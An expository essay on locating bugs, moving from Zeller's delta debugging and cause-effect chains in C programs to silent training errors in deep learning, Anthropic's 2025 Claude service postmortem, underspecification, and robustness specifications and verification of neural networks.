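Zeller illustrates the argument with the sorting program that prints 0 and 11 when a user asks it to sort 11 and 14. The user types `sample 11 14`, and these lines do the work:

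```
a = (int *)malloc((argc - 1) * sizeof(int));
for (i = 0; i < argc - 1; i++)
    a[i] = atoi(argv[i + 1]);

shell_sort(a, argc);

for (i = 0; i < argc - 1; i++)
    printf("%d ", a[i]);
```

The variable `argc` is the number of words in the command, including the program's name. The first loop copies the numbers into a list with entries `a[0]`, `a[1]` and so on. The program then sorts the list and prints it. The sorting function's `size` parameter is the number of entries to sort. It should be `argc - 1`, but the program passes `argc`, so the function also sorts whatever is in memory just after the list.

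| | `sample 9 8 7` (passes) | `sample 11 14` (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| `argc` | 4 | 3 |
| Numbers the user typed | 3 | 2 |
| `size` | 4 | 3 |
| Entries before sorting | 9, 8, 7, 1961 | 11, 14, 0 |
| Entries after sorting | 7, 8, 9, 1961 | 0, 11, 14 |
| Output | 7 8 9 | 0 11 |

(Zeller's paper gives other values for `argc` in places, but these are the ones that follow from the code.)

The passing run executes the same defect. Its extra entry is 1961, a number left over in memory. Because 1961 is larger than the other entries, it ends up last, where the program does not print it. With the same leftover value, `sample 9 8 3000` would print 8 9 1961.

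The experimenter stops both runs at the start of the sorting function and finds that 12 variables differ. Copying all 12 values from the failing run into the passing run would reproduce the failure, but fewer may be enough. The experimenter copies six of them, including `argc` and `size`, and resumes the run, but no zero appears in the output. The other six are the list's first three entries, each recorded twice because two functions have access to the list. Further tests narrow these down to `a[2]`. Changing `a[2]` from 7 to 0 in the passing run gives the output 0 8 9, and changing it from 0 to 7 in the failing run gives 7 11.

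Zeller concludes that the zero in `a[2]` causes the failure, which is true if "the failure" means a zero in the output. But the output 7 11 contains no zero and is still wrong for 11 and 14, while 0 8 9 is correct for a list of 9, 8 and 0. If the test required the correct output, changing `a[2]` to 7 would not remove the failure, although changing it to 20 would. So the experiment needs no specification of the program's state, but its result depends on how the test defines the failure.

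The experiment also misses the infected value, `size`. In the failing run `size` is 3 and should be 2, and in the passing run it is 4 and should be 3. Copying `size` from the failing run into the passing run therefore gives the passing run the correct value, and the run still passes. When both runs contain the same error, comparing them may not reveal it.

### From a variable to a line of code

In the failing run, no line had set `a[2]` before the sorting function began, so identifying `a[2]` as a cause doesn't show the programmer which line to change. In *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, Cleve and Zeller (2005) get from variables to code by looking for a *cause transition*, the moment when one variable stops being a cause of the failure and another becomes one.

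At the start of the run, the cause is `argc`. If the experimenter lowers it from 4 to 3 in the passing run, the program stores only 9 and 8 but sorts a leftover value with them. If the leftover is 0, as it was in the failing run, the program prints 0 8. When the sorting function begins, the cause is `a[2]`. The experimenter repeats the comparison at a moment between these two points, finds which variable is the cause there, and narrows the search to the interval in which the cause changes.

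Zeller places the transition at the call `shell_sort(a, argc)`. In Cleve and Zeller's step-by-step account, the search narrows it only to the interval from the copying loop to that call, because the passing run goes through the loop once more than the failing run and the experimenter can compare states only where both runs have reached the same point. Their search also finds two later transitions inside the sorting function, where the zero moves from `a[2]` into a temporary variable and then into `a[0]`.

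A programmer reading the call can see that it passes the wrong length. Changing the call to `shell_sort(a, argc - 1)` makes the program print 11 14, which confirms that the original call caused the failure.

### Delta debugging

The procedure that narrowed 12 differences to one is *delta debugging*, which Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt first developed for program inputs. Simple halving is enough when a single difference produces the failure. But often the failure needs several differences together, and half an input may be invalid. A test can therefore pass, fail in the original way, or be *unresolved*, which covers every other outcome, such as a message that the input is invalid.

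Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, gives a version that shrinks a failing input:

1. Divide the input into two parts and test each part alone. If one fails, discard the other and start again with the part that failed.
2. If neither fails, remove each part in turn and test what is left. If the remainder still fails, keep it and continue with parts of the same size.
3. If nothing fails, divide the input into twice as many parts and repeat.
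4. Stop when each part is a single element and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Suppose an input has eight elements, and the program fails only if elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present. If only one or two of them are present, the test is unresolved. The algorithm first tests each half of the input. Neither half fails, because the first contains only element 1 of the three and the second contains only 7 and 8. The algorithm then tests quarters, and none of those fails alone either. When it removes elements 3 and 4, the program still fails on the remaining six, so it discards that pair. It discards 5 and 6 in the same way, then starts removing single elements and discards 2. Removing any of the other three stops the failure, so the algorithm returns 1, 7 and 8, after 19 different tests.

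The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing input may still exist. For example, an unnecessary pair of brackets will stay if removing either one alone makes the input invalid. Guaranteeing the smallest failing input could require testing every combination of elements, and there are 256 combinations for eight elements and over a million for 20.

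A second version, which narrows down program states as well as inputs, works from both ends. It shrinks the failing input whenever a test fails and enlarges the passing input whenever a test passes, until the two differ as little as possible. This is usually much faster. If every test clearly passes or fails, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, but in the worst case it grows with the square. On inputs of random characters that crashed `flex`, a Unix tool, Zeller needed more than 34,000 tests to shrink each input and at most 51 to isolate a difference of one character. But the two inputs shared about 7,800 other characters, and the programmer would also have to understand what those contributed.

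Delta debugging can also report a cause that played no part in the original failure. Zeller imagines a program that fails whenever an opening tag has no closing tag. The input `<A></A><B>` fails because of `<B>`. If the algorithm happens to cut the input after `<A>`, that piece fails too, and the algorithm returns `<A>`, which had a closing tag in the original. This example breaks *monotonicity*, the assumption that if an input does not fail, no part of it fails. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists monotonicity among the method's core assumptions.

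Programmers still use the method to shorten inputs that trigger bugs, and *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) describes it as the most popular way to do so. Each input format tends to need its own adaptation of the method, so in that paper a language model writes the program that shortens the input. The shortened input then goes to models that repair the code.

### Two crashes in large programs

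In July 1999, the web browser Mozilla had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified. Zeller took one that described a crash during printing. The user reported opening a search page, changing the print margins, printing to a file and then doing the same again. A recording of the session contained 95 user actions. After 82 automatic tests, three remained: pressing Alt and P to open the print dialogue, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. Changing the margins and printing to a file were irrelevant to the crash. Another 57 tests reduced the page from 896 lines to one, and further tests reduced that line to `<SELECT>`, the tag that begins a menu.

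This gives the developers a much better bug report, but they still don't know which part of Mozilla to repair. *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) extended the search to the program itself, using GCC, a widely used C compiler. One version of GCC crashed on a short piece of C code. Delta debugging took 21 tests, or about two seconds, to narrow the cause to the characters `+1.0`. Removing only the plus sign or only the number left invalid C, so those tests were unresolved.

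Adding 1.0 is perfectly legal in C, so the defect had to be in the compiler. Zeller ran GCC on two files that differed only by `+1.0`, stopped both runs at the same three places with a debugger, and applied delta debugging to the values in memory. (Activation patching, a method for studying neural networks, uses the same kind of swap.)

At the start, the passing and failing runs of GCC differed only in the name of the file. Halfway through, there were 871 differences. Delta debugging first copied about half of them into the passing run, but GCC stopped with a message about an inconsistent state, so the outcome was unresolved. Smaller groups worked better, and after 44 tests one difference remained, an extra node for the addition in the tree that GCC builds to represent the code. Shortly before the crash there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests narrowed them to a single pointer that made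 one node of the tree its own grandchild. GCC followed this loop until it crashed.

The experiments produced this chain from file name to extra node to loop without a specification. To find the defect, Zeller had to judge which of these states were intended. The extra node was intended, because the code contained an addition, but a tree must not contain a loop. The state had therefore gone wrong between those two points, and three more comparisons led to seven lines of code that rewrote (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c but used the same object for both copies of c. The developers fixed this in the next version by copying the object.

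### How well the experiments locate defects

Cleve and Zeller tested whether cause transitions could replace that judgement. In GCC, the last of nine transitions was at the line `return x;`, but the defect was in the code that had just computed `x`. Only the failing run had executed that code, so there was no passing state to compare it with. Still, a programmer who examined all nine transitions and the code directly connected to them would have read very little of the program's 338,000 lines.

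They also tried the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small programs, each with one defect that researchers had inserted. A transition fell exactly on the defect in about 5% of cases. In 26%, a programmer working outwards from the transitions would have found the defect after reading at most a tenth of the code, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. Zeller's slides *Locating Failure Causes* show that two statistical methods from the same year did better, although they used thousands of runs instead of two. These figures hold only if the programmer recognises the defect on reaching it, and most of Parnin and Orso's students did not.

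Copying only part of one run's state into another can also make the mixed run do something that neither original run did. Sumner and Zhang show this in *Comparative Causality* with a program that sets `y` to 5 if `y` is above 1 and `z` is below 6, and otherwise adds 1 to `y`. It then prints `y`. One run starts with `y` = 1 and `z` = 3 and prints 2. The other starts with `y` = 2 and `z` = 6 and prints 3. Both runs add 1, so the outputs differ only because of `y`. But copying `y` = 2 into the first run makes the condition true, and the program prints 5. Delta debugging then wrongly reports `z` as part of the cause, because copying both values is the only way to get 3.

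Sumner and Zhang found such effects in 11 of the 15 real bugs they examined. In five, delta debugging missed a cause because the failing run had skipped a step that the passing run executed. An experiment can therefore correctly show what happens when a value changes and still mislead a programmer about what happened in the original run. They propose swapping values in both directions and restricting the mixed run to the paths and data connections of the two original runs.

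### Which cause is the defect

The value of `argc` in the sorting program was a cause of the failure, but it was not an error, because the command contained three words. The value of `a[2]` was not an error either, because the program should never have used it. The call to the sorting function was also a cause, but Zeller describes it as an error only after assuming that `size` means the number of entries in the list.

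Without that assumption, other repairs are just as good. Zeller points out that a programmer could decide that `size` means one more than the number of entries, and change the sorting function to match. That edit, `i < size - 1` instead of `i < size` in one loop, is as small as changing the call, so looking for the smallest change doesn't decide between them. The programmer could also lower `argc` and adjust the loops that use it, or introduce a new variable. Each of these edits makes `sample 11 14` print the right answer. But if other code called the sorting function with the true length, the edit inside the function would leave the last entry of every such list unsorted. The programmer chooses to change the call because of what they think `size` is for.

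The GCC developers likewise had several ways to stop the crash. They could have rejected `+1.0`, never created nodes for addition, or broken the loop in the tree. As Zeller observes, these are causally equivalent, but a programmer needs a repair that also prevents similar failures and preserves what the compiler can already do. Cleve and Zeller give the extreme example of a variable that the program never initializes. The missing line could go almost anywhere before the variable's first use, so no method could predict where a programmer would put it.

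An experiment can narrow thousands of values in a program's state to the few that cause a failure, without a specification of what the state should be. But deciding which of these is the defect requires judging what each part of the program should do. Zeller expected programmers to make that judgment, as they do in algorithmic debugging.

### Four conditions for locating a bug

Locating and repairing a bug by comparing intended and actual behaviour relies on four conditions:

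1. *Someone or something can judge the output.* For delta debugging, the test must also recognise the original failure. When Zeller counted any crash of the document formatter `nroff` as a failure, one input shrank to two or three characters. When he required a crash at the same place in the program, more than 50 remained, so the shorter input had caused a different crash.

2. *Someone can judge intermediate values.* Algorithmic debugging needs this at every step. Experiments can find causes without it, but the programmer needs it to decide which cause is the defect. Sometimes a partial rule is enough, such as the rule that a tree contains no loops.

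3. *People can read the system's state, alter it and run the system again.* Some of the state may lie outside the program, for instance in a file. Reruns must also be repeatable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that the classical method assumes a test always gives the same result, and develops versions for systems in which it may not.

4. *There is a place where a change removes the failure and leaves the rest of the system's behaviour intact.* In the GCC case, Zeller found two compiler options that each prevented the crash. One of them, `-ffast-math`, could alter what the compiled program computes, so he rejected it as a workaround. Copying the shared object stopped the crash and left the compiler free to keep rewriting expressions in the same way.

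## Which faults in deep learning are ordinary software bugs

A deep-learning system contains a lot of ordinary code. Engineers write the training program, which uses a framework such as PyTorch to compute gradients and update weights. The framework relies on compilers, drivers and fast arithmetic routines, and other code serves the trained network to users. People wrote all of this code for a definite purpose, so a programmer can often tell whether its intermediate values are correct, even if nobody can say what a particular weight is for. For example, plain gradient descent must lower a weight whose gradient is positive, so a program that raises it has a bug.

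Ordinary software bugs in deep learning code can be hard to notice because a network may still learn something despite them. PyTorch, for example, adds each new gradient to the previous ones unless the program clears them with a call to `zero_grad()`. If the programmer forgets the call and two successive gradients are 2 and 1.5, the program doesn't crash, but the second update uses 3.5 instead of 1.5.

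Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, include this mistake in a study of 88 *silent* training errors, which harm the result without obviously disrupting the run. They traced 32% to the user's code, 32% to the framework, 12% each to mathematical routines and hardware, and 8% to compilers. They chose well-documented cases with known causes, so the proportions may differ among silent errors in general.

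### Why a loss that will not fall has many explanations

Developers often find that the loss will not fall. A network with a single weight shows why this symptom reveals little about the cause. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by a weight w, and the ideal weight is w*. If the loss is the squared error, then

L = (wx − w*x)²

and each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between w and w* by the same factor:

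new distance = (1 − 2ηx²) × old distance

With x = 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, the factor is 0.8, so the gap between the weight and w* shrinks by a fifth at each step. With η = 1 the factor is −1, so the weight jumps between two points on either side of w* and the loss stays the same. With η = 0.000001 the weight hardly moves, so the loss also looks flat.

Badly scaled data can have the same effect as a high learning rate. Image files often store a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255, which engineers normally rescale before training. If they forget, x may be 255 instead of 1. With η = 0.1, the factor is then about −13,000, and the weight grows until the computer can no longer represent it and the loss becomes "NaN" (not a number). Either dividing the data by 255 or dividing the learning rate by 255² would fix this.

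A layer that passes no signal can also stop the loss from falling. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero outputs nothing but zero if its sum is negative for every example. The gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is then zero, so gradient descent never changes them. Unsuitable starting weights or a high learning rate can put a whole layer in this state.

*DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, from the programmers' question site Stack Overflow. A developer wanted a yes-or-no answer from a network with one output, but passed that output through *softmax*, the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. With a single score s, softmax gives exp(s)/exp(s), which is 1 whatever the input. The developer should have used the sigmoid function, which turns a single score into a number between 0 and 1.

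### Rules about healthy training

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) presents a tool that monitors values during training, much as a programmer watches variables in a debugger. After each batch of examples, it averages every layer's outputs, weights and gradients. It reports an error if an average is infinite or NaN, if it is zero in at least a quarter of the iterations, or if it has not changed for 50 iterations. It also reports a problem if the loss and accuracy stop improving for a long time. The report identifies the layer and whether the error arose while the network was computing outputs or gradients.

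DeepLocalize was tried on another program from Stack Overflow, a two-layer network for sorting inputs into ten classes. The network was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. The developer had used the squared error as the loss, although −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, suits a classifier better. The developer had also left out the *activation functions*, the fixed functions that units apply to their sums. Without them, two layers can do no more than one. DeepLocalize reported an error in the gradients of the second layer and did not identify the loss function, which was also at fault. But the gradient computation starts from the loss and reaches the last layer first, so a developer who knows this can work back one step to the loss. With a new loss function and activation functions added, the network was right 96% of the time.

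DeepLocalize detected 34 of 40 faulty programs and located the fault in 21. The checks built into Keras, the library these programs used, detected 32 and located none. DeepLocalize sometimes named the wrong layer, because an error in one layer's values affects the layers next to it.

DeepDiagnosis extends this approach to eight symptoms, including these five:

| Symptom | What triggers a report | Possible causes |
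|---|---|---|
| Dead units | More than 70% of a layer's units output zero | Learning rate, starting weights, a large negative constant |
| Exploding values | A value becomes infinite or NaN | Learning rate, starting weights, input data |
| Unchanged weights | Values stay the same over five steps | Learning rate, starting weights, method of updating weights, loss or last activation function |
| Vanishing gradient | The average size of the gradients is below 0.0000001 | Learning rate, starting weights, too many layers, activation functions |
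| Loss not decreasing | The loss is no lower than its average over the previous five steps | Learning rate, training data, number of layers, activation functions |

An unsuitable learning rate can cause any of the eight symptoms, so DeepDiagnosis applies further rules, starting with the most frequent cause, and recommends a change. For the yes-or-no network, it correctly recommended replacing the last activation function. Of 53 faulty programs, it identified 46 as faulty, located the fault in 34 and recommended a correct change for 28.

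These rules take the place of a specification, but they describe training in general and leave out what the network is for. Like a check for crashes, they miss any fault that leaves the values looking normal. DeepLocalize missed a program that replaced every negative prediction with zero, although some of the right answers were negative. A tool also can't treat every wrong answer as evidence of a bug because, as Wardat and colleagues point out, a correct training program can produce a network that misclassifies some examples.

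Some expectations about training are more exact. Before training, a network that chooses among ten equally likely classes should give each a probability of about 0.1, so its loss should be near −ln 0.1, or 2.3. TheDeepChecker, presented in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), makes this check. *torchtest2* (2026) needs only a model and one batch of data, and checks properties such as whether the weights change and whether one example affects the result for another.

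### Rules from healthy runs

Handwritten rules are hard to keep up to date because frameworks change quickly. Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, infers rules from programs that people trust, such as official tutorials. It records the programs' function calls and values, generates possible relations between them, and keeps those that hold in the records. It also infers the conditions under which each relation holds.

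BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, shows why these conditions matter. Its developers trained it in 2022 on 384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in deep learning. They split the large layers between GPUs but kept copies of certain small layers on several GPUs, and these copies were supposed to stay identical. The code was meant to limit the size of the gradients, but for the copied layers it did so only on the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the error went unnoticed for 10 days. Checking that weights were equal across GPUs would have exposed the error at once, but this check applies only to the copied layers, because the GPUs are supposed to hold different weights for the split layers.

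Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training iteration. Existing methods caught only two, according to the researchers' university (University of Michigan, 2025). TrainCheck also found six unknown bugs in popular libraries, all later confirmed. But like Daikon, it uses a description of how some programs behave as a standard for others. This works only if the example programs are correct and the new program is meant to behave as they do.

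### Comparison with a reference

Engineers can also compare each part of a training run with a separate implementation. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Amazon. The references it compares against include the official code released with a model and calculations that the system repeats at higher precision.

One framework transposed some weight matrices when loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so their shape stayed the same and no error appeared. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. A coding agent preparing the tests noticed the defect in the loading code, and a comparison of gradients with the official implementation confirmed it.

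Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across three frameworks and five models. Of the silent problems, 29 first showed up when individual parts were compared with a reference, and only one first showed up in checks on whole runs. The diagnosis located the faulty code for 50 of the 61 problems. Comparing parts with a reference is close to algorithmic debugging, with the reference supplying the intended values.

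The comparison cannot require exact equality, because computers round numbers and two correct programs may round differently. For a group of gradients g and the reference values g_ref, Plumbline computes the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers. It then computes the same kind of relative error between the gradients of two runs with identical settings, and between the reference's own gradients at higher and lower precision. The check fails if s is more than four times the larger of these two measurements. In runs with no known defect, s reached up to 3.44 times that amount, and in the faulty runs that failed it was at least 4.35 times. That is a narrow gap. *TTrace* (2025), which also compares intermediate values with a reference program, derives its thresholds from a mathematical bound on rounding errors.

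The method also needs a trustworthy reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newly released model, had no suitable separate implementation to compare against, so Plumbline could not check its layers. Even with a good reference, the method can show only that a framework trains the network as the network's makers defined it, not that the trained network will behave as anyone wants.

### When several repairs are equally good

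In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared DeepDiagnosis with three other tools. UMLAUT and Neuralint apply handwritten rules, and DeepFD uses classifiers trained on programs with known faults. They tested the tools on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen had artificial faults, and nine had real faults, the only ones out of 58 that earlier researchers could reliably reproduce.

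Each program had one accepted repair, and Humbatova and colleagues treated whatever that repair changed as the fault. *Recall* is the proportion of these faults that a tool identified, and *precision* is the proportion of its suggestions that were correct. DeepFD had the best average recall, 0.31, and Neuralint the best average precision, 0.23. DeepDiagnosis had a recall of only 0.15, although in its developers' evaluation it located the fault in 34 of 53 programs.

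The 22 programs included the ten-class network from the DeepLocalize paper. For this program, the accepted repair changed the activation functions, the loss function and the learning rate. UMLAUT named the learning rate and both layers' activation functions. DeepDiagnosis named the second layer's activation function, and Neuralint named the first layer's, along with the starting values of the constants. DeepFD named only the method of updating the weights. No tool named the loss function. The repair in the DeepLocalize paper left the learning rate unchanged, so the two research teams disagreed about which settings were wrong.

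Humbatova and colleagues then searched for other repairs. They changed one setting at a time, trained each variant ten times, and kept the variants that performed at least as well on average as the accepted repair. They found an average of 69 alternatives per artificial fault and 28 per real one. The ten-class network had 13 alternatives, which differed from the accepted repair in 9.5 of 12 settings on average.

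When these repairs also counted as correct, DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61, and the other tools improved less. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because each tool received its highest recall against any accepted repair. DeepFD often named three or four of the five types of fault it can recognise, and a list that long is more likely to match a repair when more repairs are accepted.

Still, the alternatives show that settings of this kind can have more than one right answer. Developers choose a learning rate to get an accurate network, and by that standard any combination of settings that produces one is equally good. Accuracy is a coarse standard, though, since two networks with the same score can make mistakes on different inputs. The defect in BLOOM's training was different from a poor choice of settings, because the algorithm determined which gradients the code should limit. Jiang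 and colleagues make a similar distinction, designing TrainCheck to detect violations of correctness and leaving out choices such as the learning rate.

### Causes outside the source code

Bugs in deep-learning projects are also more likely than those in other software to come from outside the project's own code. Jahan, Shah and Rahman (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems*, studied 2,365 bugs from deep-learning projects and 2,913 from other software. They classified 40% of the deep-learning bugs as *extrinsic*, almost four times the proportion in other software. An extrinsic bug has an external cause, such as hardware, the operating system, another developer's library or a changed requirement. In one case, a translation model worked on a computer's first GPU but failed on the second.

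Jahan and colleagues also tested four tools that locate faulty code by comparing source code with the text of a bug report. The tools performed 31% to 34% worse on deep-learning projects than on other software. They do not examine values from a run, so this result doesn't directly measure how well the classical method of comparing intended and actual values works. But a programmer using that method may likewise have to follow an error into a library or a chip that they did not build.

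Debugging normally assumes that the hardware works. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs that occasionally compute wrong results during training without triggering their built-in protections. ByteDance engineers find the defective GPUs with a system that reruns the exact computation on the data that produced the failure. The system has resolved 40 incidents. Compilers can also silently produce wrong results, but according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), researchers have studied them less than libraries or users' code.

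### Three bugs in the service behind Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims to give users answers of the same quality on all of them.

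One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

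On 25 August, engineers also introduced a wrong setting on TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. In the same week, a change to the code that selects tokens exposed a bug in the TPU compiler.

The difference between intended and actual behaviour was hard to see because Claude chooses tokens at random, so even a healthy system gives varied answers. Anthropic relied mainly on benchmark scores, which summarise many answers. Suppose that 10% of answers from the right servers were poor, compared with 20% from the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall share of poor answers would rise only from 10% to 10.08%. Claude also often recovered from an isolated mistake, which hid some of the damage from the tests. Privacy rules limited engineers' access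 to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints had no obvious single cause.

Anyone could recognise the stray characters as an error without a reference answer. Engineers identified the problem and reversed the change on 2 September, then added a test for unexpected characters. They began correcting the routing on 4 September. Anthropic does not explain step by step how they traced the routing error, but says users' examples helped to isolate the problems. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

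The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024. Claude's code is meant to discard very unlikely tokens and choose among the rest, but engineers found that on TPUs it sometimes discarded the most probable token as well, and they added a workaround. The error occurred because the model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the code could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4008 round to the same number at 16 bits, while at 32 bits the second is larger.

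In August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. The code used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers isolated it in a small test program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. They could recognise the error without knowing what Claude should have written, because the largest numbers in a list are the same on any chip.

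Anthropic sent the test program to the compiler's developers and switched to an exact method. It had already reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and reversed it for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

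## Whether a trained network has a specification

Anthropic's engineers knew what the faulty code for finding the most probable tokens should have returned. If all the code around the call filter is correct and the network still blocks the user's doctor, an engineer tracing the failure through the learned weights would have to judge the output, and then the intermediate values that the network computed. Both judgements need a standard, which could be the labelled examples, the loss function, properties that people can state mathematically, or written documents about how a model should behave.

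### Labelled examples and the loss

Engineers usually keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished network on them. Each *held-out* example's label serves as a test oracle. If the network's output differs from the label, the network is normally at fault, but sometimes the label is wrong, as when a patient reports an appointment reminder as a nuisance. An engineer who notices such an error will correct the label, so the intention behind the labels takes precedence over the labels themselves.

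Labels also don't specify the correct output for most inputs. One call filter might block numbers that ring many people early in the morning, and another might block numbers whose calls people cut short. Only the first would block a doctor's surgery that rings its patients early in the morning, but if both rules fit every training example, we can't tell from the labels which is right.

For a language model, the labels are the next tokens in existing text, and that text may be wrong. If a web page gives the wrong date for a battle, a network that predicts that date matches the label, but it would still give a wrong answer to a user who asked when the battle took place.

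A lower loss doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose two filters give the right answer these probabilities for three calls, and a filter is wrong whenever the probability is below 0.5:

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Average loss | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | None |
| Filter B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Call 3 |

Filter B has the lower loss, so training favours it, even though it makes a mistake that filter A avoids. The loss ranks whole networks by an average and doesn't determine whether a single output is correct. Engineers don't treat it as the final standard either. They change the loss if minimising it produces a filter that nobody wants.

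### Equal test scores and different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures with added blur, coarse pixels or altered contrast. Networks trained to detect eye disease in scans showed the same pattern when the scans came from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

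Copies of a network trained with the same code and data can differ in how well they handle blurred pictures. An engineer who chooses among them by held-out score is in effect choosing that behaviour at random. Since the code is the same, a copy that does badly on blurred pictures has no defective line to find. An engineer can call it faulty only by adding a requirement that was not in the training data.

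Later researchers trained the same language models repeatedly from different seeds. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 such versions of BERT so that others could check whether a finding holds for the training procedure or only for one network. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs of small models with 14 million to 410 million weights, and found that training mostly took a very similar course whatever the seed, with some outlying runs. How much the seed matters therefore depends on the network and on which behaviour someone measures.

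### Robustness as a specification

People can state some requirements exactly without labelling every input. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) argued for treating violations of such requirements as bugs, adopting the programmer's definition of a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. Its examples of specifications include safety limits, agreement with the laws of physics, and robustness to small changes in the input.

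A network is *locally robust* at an input x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same class as x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the class the network chooses, and for images the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. Kohli and colleagues show a picture that a network classified as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078, the network was just as confident that the picture was a race car. A person sees no difference between the two versions. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the change is at most two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An input altered to cause such a mistake is called an *adversarial example*.

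Checking robustness doesn't require a label. If two pictures look the same and the network puts them in different classes, at least one answer is wrong. But a robust network may still be wrong every time, since one that gives every picture the same label never changes its answer. A network that uses more than one class must switch between them somewhere, so people can demand robustness only around selected inputs. They also have to choose a distance ε small enough that the right answer is the same for every input within that distance.

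Engineers can test for violations by searching for the worst input, but a weak search can miss it. Kohli and colleagues report that many networks that had seemed robust classified almost nothing correctly under a stronger search. They also searched for failures in agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes. The agents matched human performance on average but failed completely in some surprisingly simple mazes, and often still failed after the researchers removed walls. Random testing almost never turned up such mazes, and would have taken days to find failures that the search found within minutes, if it found them at all.

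No amount of testing can guarantee that a violation doesn't exist, because there are far too many possible inputs. *Formal verification* aims to prove it, and one method is to compute the range that each value in the network can take. Suppose a tiny call filter has inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3 and computes

a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = a₁ − a₂ − 0.1

where a positive score s means "nuisance". The score is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If each input may change by up to 0.1, then a₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and a₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score can't fall below 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, so no change of that size alters the verdict.

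If each input may change by 0.15, a₁ can be as low as 0.5 and a₂ as high as 0.5. The calculated minimum is now −0.1, so the proof fails. But the filter is robust, because the lowest score it can produce is 0.2. The calculated minimum is too low because a₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and a₂ is highest when x₁ is high, and x₁ can't be both at once. Kohli and colleagues developed a method with tighter ranges. It too can fail to prove a true property, but when it finds a proof, the guarantee is complete.

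In 2019 these methods did not scale easily to modern networks. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has repeatedly won the field's annual competition since 2021, can handle image networks with millions of weights, according to its developers. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, and they also lack a suitable property to prove, because nobody has a formula that defines a helpful answer.

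### Whether adversarial examples are bugs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) disputes that the network is at fault in cases like the sloth. The paper uses "feature" to mean a pattern in the input that helps to predict the label, rather than a feature in a network's activations.

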